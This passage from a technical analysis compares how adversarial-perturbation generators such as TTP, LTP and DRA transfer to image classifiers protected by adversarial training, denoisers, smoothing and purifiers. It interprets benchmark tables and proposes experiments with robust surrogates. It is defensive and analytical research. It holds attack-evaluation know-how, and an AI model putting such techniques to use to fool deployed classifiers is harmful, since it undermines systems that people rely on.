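| Adversarial, l2 strength 0.5 | 73.16 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 30.94 | 58.25 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity 0.5/255 | 73.73 | 4.63 | 14.23 | 46.82 | 70.22 |
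| Adversarial, l-infinity 1/255 | 72.05 | 0.56 | 1.24 | 16.35 | 34.21 |

Training a classifier against changes of half a brightness level reduces TTP's success rate to 4.63%, even though TTP can change each colour value by up to 32 times as much. This is probably because even such weak adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on many of the patterns that TTP produces. The drop is hard to explain as resistance to small changes carrying over to larger ones.

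This protection lowers accuracy only slightly. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.15% of clean images correctly, and training at 0.5/255 reduces that by 2.4 points. Training only on stylised images reduces it by 16 points, and TTP still succeeds on 30.17% of images. Adding ordinary photographs to the stylised ones restores most of the accuracy, but TTP then succeeds on 87.40% of images, apparently because the network still uses texture when it is available, even though it has also learned to classify images without it.

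Larger budgets and more surrogates both help the attacker. With four surrogates and a budget of 32, TTP gets 70.22% of images classified as the target class when the victim was trained at the weaker l-infinity strength, and 34.21% at the stronger one. But changes of that size are much easier to see, and both training strengths are at the weak end of the range. The collection these victims come from also includes ResNet-50s trained at up to 8/255, where clean accuracy falls to 54.53%.

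Per-image attacks did even worse in the same paper. On a smaller set of source images, the best one made the 0.5/255 model predict the target class for 0.6% of images at a budget of 16 and 4.7% at a budget of 32. TTP therefore still outperforms per-image attacks, but neither would be much use at a budget of 16.

### Reading the benchmark's defence columns

The benchmark tests generators against all five of its defences at a perturbation budget of 16. "AT" is an adversarially trained classifier from Wong and colleagues, which learned from images perturbed to fool it. The success rates include images that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation.

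| Untargeted attack | Type | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Per-image | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| ADA | Generator | 38.4 | 1.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| dSVA | Generator | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| CDA | Generator | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
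| LTP | Generator | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| OPS | Per-image | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | Per-image | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

Most of the errors behind LTP's 41.1% on the adversarially trained model must have been there before the attack. I-FGSM, one of the weakest attacks in the benchmark, scores 39.7%, and no attack scores below ADA's 38.4%. Such different attacks are unlikely to have nearly the same effect.

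The benchmark gives no results for clean images, but Wong and colleagues do. Their ImageNet classifiers misclassify 39.10% of unperturbed validation images when trained at a strength of 2/255, and 44.55% when trained at 4/255. The benchmark uses a different set of 1,000 images, on which the clean error rate is probably no higher than about 39%, because an attack would rarely correct more predictions than it spoils.

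If the clean error is 39%, LTP raises it by about two points, which means it would have changed roughly 3% of the correct predictions. CDA would have changed about 5%. If the images are easier and the clean error is only 35%, LTP's figure rises to 9%. Either way, LTP has little effect on this robust classifier, though it fools several ordinary networks on more than 98% of images.

The adversarially trained model is still vulnerable to direct attack. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on their classifiers, the error rate rose to 57% for the 2/255 model at a budget of 2, and to 70% for the 4/255 model at a budget of 4. Both attacks do more damage than LTP does with a budget of 16. Many small perturbations fool these models, but generators trained against ordinary classifiers don't find them.

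Randomised smoothing gives similar results. I-FGSM scores 26.2% against it and LTP 29.4%, so most of LTP's apparent success is probably clean error again. The paper on skip connections tested a version of this defence in which the noise has a variance of 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that noise is far larger than a perturbation of 16/255 and could easily mask fine patterns.

HGD offers hardly any protection against the stronger generators. LTP fools it on 97.3% of images, compared with 98.8% for an undefended Inception-v3. The denoiser does remove some patterns, since ADA's success rate falls from 75.9% on Inception-v3 to 1.4% against HGD. The results likely differ because a trained denoiser removes only perturbations like those it learned from.

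The five generators rank differently against the two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure. dSVA is the weakest against NRP, at 15.3%, and the strongest against DiffPure, at 46.9%. LTP is strong against NRP but the weakest against DiffPure. The average over all defences hides these differences, which an attacker or defender would want to know.

Purifiers can also fail on data unlike what they were trained on. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) found that NRP worked on ImageNet but appeared ineffective on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it was trained on the larger photographs in COCO. DiffPure did poorly on CIFAR-100 when its diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10. It also took roughly 160 to 210 times as long as NRP, which could rule it out for services that classify many images.

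Targeted generators do much worse against most of the defences:

| Targeted generator | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 0.2 | 57.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| M3D | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AIM | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Errors on clean images hardly affect these figures, because a wrong label is rarely the target. No generator makes the adversarially trained model predict the target for more than two images in 1,000. The NRP results contrast with the claim by Naseer and colleagues that targeted attacks break input-processing defences, including NRP. Their plots show that NRP resisted better at budgets up to 16, then quickly failed as the budget grew.

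Nearly all targeted per-image attacks fail in the same way. L2T, the best of them on ordinary networks, also scores 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. OPS is the exception at 45.2%, but that figure is hard to believe. OPS reaches the target on only 19.7% of images against an ordinary VGG-16, and its results on all five defences look more like the rate of any misclassification than the rate of misclassification as the target label.

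### What DRA changes

Untargeted perturbations from DRA and OPS can transfer to the adversarially trained model without any access to it. The model's error rate is 39% on clean images. DRA raises it to 70.8%, changing about half of the model's correct predictions, and OPS raises it to 60.9%, changing about a third.

DRA fine-tunes the usual ResNet-50 surrogate with an additional loss. This loss trains the surrogate's gradient to match the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. An attack that follows this gradient should remove the features that make the image look like its class, and rely less on quirks of one network.

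In the benchmark, attacks that alter the surrogate use MI-FGSM by default. MI-FGSM with the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 40.6% on the adversarially trained model and 27.4% against randomised smoothing, while DRA scores 70.8% and 85.7%. If DRA uses this default, its improvement comes almost entirely from the surrogate. OPS varies both the surrogate and the image, so its results don't show which change is responsible.

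This makes it doubtful that the use of a generator is what causes these attacks to fail against adversarially trained models. Generators learn from the surrogate's gradients, and nearly all of them have been trained with ordinary classifiers as surrogates.

### Surrogates that are themselves robust

If ordinary and adversarially trained models rely on different features, an adversarially trained surrogate should help against adversarially trained victims. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this with a per-image attack in *Defense That Attacks*. They used pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and the other with "free" adversarial training, which uses less computation to train a network on its own adversarial examples. Four architectures served as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims. The attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients along a path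 from a black image to the photograph. The table shows the victims' average accuracy at a budget of 16, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained victims by 35 points. The effect holds across architectures. Accuracy fell to 9.02% when the surrogate and victim were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, and to 11.95% when both were vision transformers.

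Awad and colleagues also compare across the top row, and take the lower accuracy of the adversarially trained victims (13.16% against 26.58%) as a sign that adversarial training gives models a shared weakness. That comparison is less reliable because adversarially trained models usually misclassify more clean images. Comparing surrogates within one column avoids this problem because the victims are the same.

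In the right-hand column, the adversarially trained surrogate beats the ordinary one by about six points against ordinary victims. This is evidence against a simple version of the "different features" explanation, because an adversarially trained surrogate would do poorly against ordinary victims if the two kinds of model used entirely separate features. In Jiang and Chen's experiment, its advantage without random resizing was 32 points.

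These results are easier to explain if ordinary classifiers use the features that adversarially trained classifiers rely on, plus many others. Perturbations that disturb the shared features would then fool both kinds of classifier, while those that disturb only the additional features would fool only ordinary ones. Attacking an ordinary surrogate does not favor the shared features, and the additional ones may be easier to disturb with small changes.

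The same idea could explain CDA's early stopping. A generator might first learn broad patterns that affect both kinds of model, then finer ones that fool its surrogate more reliably. Because the perturbation budget is fixed, the finer patterns would partly replace the broad ones, so success against an adversarially trained victim could fall rather than level off. Nobody has measured this directly in a generator.

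Generators trained against robust surrogates are rare. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes one from a 2018 attack-and-defence competition. It followed the style of Baluja and Fischer and was trained against a group of networks that included an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Many of the competition's defences used that same publicly available network, so the attack was partly white-box against them. The paper advises defenders to combine the network with another one, because most attackers would already be attacking it directly.

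A more informative experiment would train two LTP generators on the same photographs, one against an ordinary ResNet-50 and one against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. Testing both on clean images and their perturbed versions, using adversarially trained networks with other architectures, would show whether the surrogate limits the generators' success. The same test would be harder for TTP, because a targeted attack also has to reproduce the features by which the victim recognises the chosen class. Suitable classifiers are already public, so the main work would be training the generators.
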